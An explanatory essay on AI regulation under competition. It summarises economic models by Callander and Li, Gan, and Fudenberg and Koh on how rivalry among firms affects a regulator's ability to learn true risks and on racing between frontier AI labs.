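*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) presents an economic model in which competition between firms makes it harder for a regulator to learn what they know. This weakens the case for relying on rivals to expose a frontier AI developer that understates its risk, even though they would like to do so and understand its technology better than most officials do.

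### Who knows what, and who speaks

The regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, already dominates the market with the old technology. The other firms, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one. Every firm, including the incumbent, has developed a new product, and the value of each product is an independent random draw. If the regulator approves, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market and earns that product's value.

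The regulator wants the public to have the most valuable product and doesn't care who sells it. It also counts an extra loss, representing harm to society, if the winning product's value falls below a threshold.

First, the firms learn the value of every new product, while the regulator knows only the odds. Then the firms simultaneously recommend approval, recommend prohibition or stay silent. Finally, the regulator decides. The recommendations are cheap talk, and the regulator has no fines, payments or binding rules to make the firms report honestly.

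In the equilibrium that Callander and Li study, each firm recommends whatever would earn it the most, and stays silent if it earns nothing either way. The regulator knows this and infers what it can from each recommendation.

### One firm and three

Suppose the old product is worth 60, and each new product is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The regulator considers a product harmful if it is worth less than 50, and counts an extra loss of 200 if a harmful product wins the market.

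If the incumbent is the only firm, it recommends approval when its new product is worth more than 60. The regulator wants the same thing, so it follows the advice and approves 40 percent of the time.

If two entrants join the incumbent, each entrant recommends approval whenever it has the best new product, whether that product is worth 90 or 20, because it earns nothing from the old technology. The regulator can tell from this who would win, but not whether the product is any good. The incumbent still never recommends a harmful product, but it now recommends prohibiting some good ones. If its new product is worth 80 and an entrant's is worth 90, approval would raise the public's benefit from 60 to 90, but the incumbent would lose everything, so it recommends prohibition.

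Without useful advice, the regulator prohibits the technology. The best of the three new products is worth 75 on average, but a one-in-eight chance of harm lowers that by 25 to 50, which is less than the old product is worth. Only the incumbent can therefore change the regulator's mind. The best new product has a 78 percent chance of beating the old one, but the incumbent owns it only a third of the time, so the regulator approves the technology 26 percent of the time.

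| Firms | Average value of best new product | Chance that it beats the old one | Chance of approval | Average public benefit, counting harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 40% | 40% | 68.0 |
| 2 | 67 | 64% | 32% | 66.9 |
| 3 | 75 | 78% | 26% | 66.1 |
| 4 | 80 | 87% | 97% | 71.0 |

Callander and Li prove that if the regulator would prohibit the technology without advice, the chance of approval and the public benefit both fall as more firms join. Yet the technology's expected benefit rises, because the best product tends to be better when there are more to choose from. The higher expected benefit doesn't itself make approval less likely, since the incumbent would recommend approval more often if the products improved while the number of firms stayed the same.

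The pattern does not hold once there is a fourth firm. The technology then looks good enough for the regulator to approve it without advice, and the regulator rejects it only if no firm recommends approval. In that case, the regulator knows that the incumbent has the best new product and still prefers its old one. But if an entrant has the best product and it is harmful, the regulator gets no useful warning, because the incumbent would object to an entrant's product even if it were good.

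### Arrow's replacement effect in reverse

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a newcomer has more reason to innovate than a monopolist. Suppose a monopolist already makes 60 and a new product would make 70. The monopolist would gain only 10 from the new product, because the new profit replaces the old, while a newcomer would gain the full 70. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, and it suggests that competition brings more innovation.

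Callander and Li assume that the firms have already innovated and ask whether the regulator will let the results reach the market. The entrant is so eager for approval that it would recommend a product worth 30 as readily as one worth 70, which means the regulator can't judge the product's value from its advice. More competition can therefore reduce how much innovation reaches the market.

One historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s, RCA, the dominant company in AM radio, told the American regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM and with early television. The regulator cited these untestable fears when it restricted FM, which delayed the technology by more than a decade. RCA profited when FM finally spread.

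The regulator could encourage the incumbent to report honestly by offering it a temporary monopoly on the new technology. Suppose again that the incumbent's new product is worth 80 a year and an entrant's is worth 90, and that the incumbent values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's. The incumbent would prefer approval to earning 60 a year indefinitely only if the monopoly lasted at least 14 years, far longer than any AI model stays on the market. Callander and Li also consider letting the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. In the three-firm example, this would raise the public benefit from 66.1 to 78.2, the maximum possible, but the entrant would sell for nothing and so would have had no reason to innovate.

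### Playing rivals against each other

This pessimism depends on which equilibrium the firms play. With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which every firm recommends what is best for the public and the regulator ignores a lone dissenter, so no firm can gain by lying alone. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because firms that gain nothing from the decision would have to lobby for the winner's benefit.

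Comparing developers' reports can also sustain an outcome in which they all lie. Suppose three developers all know that a certain kind of model carries a 10 percent risk, and the regulator believes the majority. Once two of them report the same number, the third can't change the regulator's conclusion, whether that number is the true 10 percent or a false 1 percent. Developers with similar models awaiting approval would prefer that the regulator believe 1 percent. With only two developers, the regulator can't tell which one lied if their reports differ, so it would have to punish both.

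Cross-reports are therefore most useful when the developers know about the same risk, they can't coordinate their answers, and at least one of them would lose if the regulator believed a falsely low estimate. The first condition is hard to meet. Plosser and Santos could compare banks' risk estimates because the banks had lent to the same borrowers. AI developers mostly rate their own models, so if one reports a 1 percent risk and another reports 10 percent, both might be right. A regulator could instead ask every developer the same question, such as how likely a model with given hacking skills and safeguards is to cause an accident.

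A regulator learns more from rival developers' evidence than from their opinions. If they only give estimates of a model's risk, a developer seeking approval will say 1 percent and a rival that wants approval refused will say 10 percent, whatever the true risk. But if both have the same test results and can prove them, one will show the regulator the reassuring results and the other the alarming ones.

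The regulator could also charge developers a fee for objecting to a competitor's model. Suppose a developer gains $300m if the regulator refuses the model, and each objection triggers an audit that leads to refusal for half of high-risk models and 5 percent of low-risk ones. An objection is then worth $150m on average to a developer that knows the model is high-risk, but only $15m to one that knows it is low-risk. A $100m fee would therefore deter objections to models the developer knows are low-risk, while objecting to high-risk ones would still be profitable.

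But if the audit also delays the competitor's release, and the delay is worth $200m to the rival that objects, a $100m fee no longer deters false alarms, and the fee would have to be between $215m and $350m. A rival has reason to exaggerate danger whenever the delay is worth more than the objection costs. It will be more careful about dangers its own models share, because a general warning could delay its own release too.

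### How a race raises the gain from lying

Competition can also give developers more to lose by being honest. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three. The labs also compete for commercial leadership, and each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

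A lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger enough. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. Under a common rule for all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083. Competition for the lead accounts for 0.075 of that, and most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

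These numbers are a scenario's assumptions and the results calculated from them, not estimates of real labs or real risks. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest accounts for a large share of the 0.083 mostly because of this choice.

In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when labs race and 6 percent under the common rule. The gap has two causes, the contest between labs and their failure to count all the danger from their own research. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second. The average is 65 percent, which makes the contest the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe when labs race is only 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent and the contest becomes the smaller cause.

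The labs in Gan's contest don't report their risk estimates to anyone, but the same contest would give developers more to gain from a false report. Suppose three evenly matched developers compete for a leadership prize worth $10bn, in addition to the $1bn each earns from release. A developer that truthfully reports high risk can't release its current model and needs six months to build a safer one. At the contest strength Gan uses, this delay reduces its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 24 percent, an expected loss of $0.9bn.

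A lie is now worth $1.9bn to a developer, up from $1bn. With a $2bn penalty and audits that detect a lie half the time, the regulator has to audit 98 percent of reports, up from 67 percent. If it relies on an accident charge instead, the charge has to exceed $19bn, up from $10bn.

A developer can still gain by lying when its rivals are honest. If both rivals also report high risk and wait six months, lying raises its chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent, a gain of $1.1bn. In Gan's contest, a delay doesn't reduce a developer's chance of winning if everyone waits equally long. A regulator could therefore remove the head start by requiring the same six-month trial of every frontier developer, whatever it reports. But this would also delay safe models, and foreign developers outside the rule would gain ground.

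### What rivals can't see

Developers may also hide their progress from each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that want to avoid a shared disaster but gain from being ahead of each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

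If the danger is low enough, pacing can't last, and if it is high enough, pacing can last no matter how long firms hide their progress. At intermediate levels of danger, whether pacing lasts depends on how soon each firm can see that the other has sped up. In the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys the result, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

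Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent. Safety advances at half the full speed of development, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety creates a constant disaster rate of 7.5 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 2.7 years. If the disaster rate is 5.5 percent, the maximum lag falls to five months.

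Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment. But a firm's rival is the one that needs to know the firm's hidden capability, and a confidential report to a regulator would not reassure the rival unless the regulator published some of it.

Faster disclosure doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster occurs. But a shorter delay can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, greater transparency can therefore keep both from stopping early when they otherwise would have, though a large enough increase restores early stopping.

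### A handful of frontier developers

Callander and Li's single firm is honest because a harmful product also earns it less, so their results don't necessarily mean that an AI regulator would learn more from a monopoly. In the running example, release is worth $1bn to both types. A lone developer with a 10 percent estimate would therefore still have a reason to lie and would ask for approval, although it would have less reason to rush without rivals.

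Callander and Li's model also has one incumbent, whereas several AI companies already earn money from current AI models and are developing the next ones. Callander and Li expect that more firms with something to lose would give the regulator more credible advice, but that each firm's advice would reveal less about the industry as a whole. They also assume that firms know exactly how every product will turn out. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but argue that their main result holds as long as firms know more than the regulator. It is plausible that a developer knows more than the regulator about its own model, but less plausible that it knows more about a rival's unreleased one.

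The regulator in the theoretical model makes one decision for the whole technology, while a real regulator could approve one company's AI model and refuse another's. In the United States and the European Union, developers can generally release an AI model without prior approval. The four-firm case, in which the regulator approves unless it gets bad news, is therefore the closer comparison, and the main danger is that harmful AI models are released.

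Callander and Li exclude technologies for which firms can provide hard evidence or regulators can run small experiments. Frontier AI only partly fits this restriction, because a regulator can rerun tests for some dangers but not for every possible catastrophe. Where it must rely on opinions, it should give most weight to those that go against the speaker's interest. A leading developer's call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of danger because a slowdown could also protect its lead. A developer's warning about its own model is much stronger evidence when it comes just before a release the developer could otherwise make.
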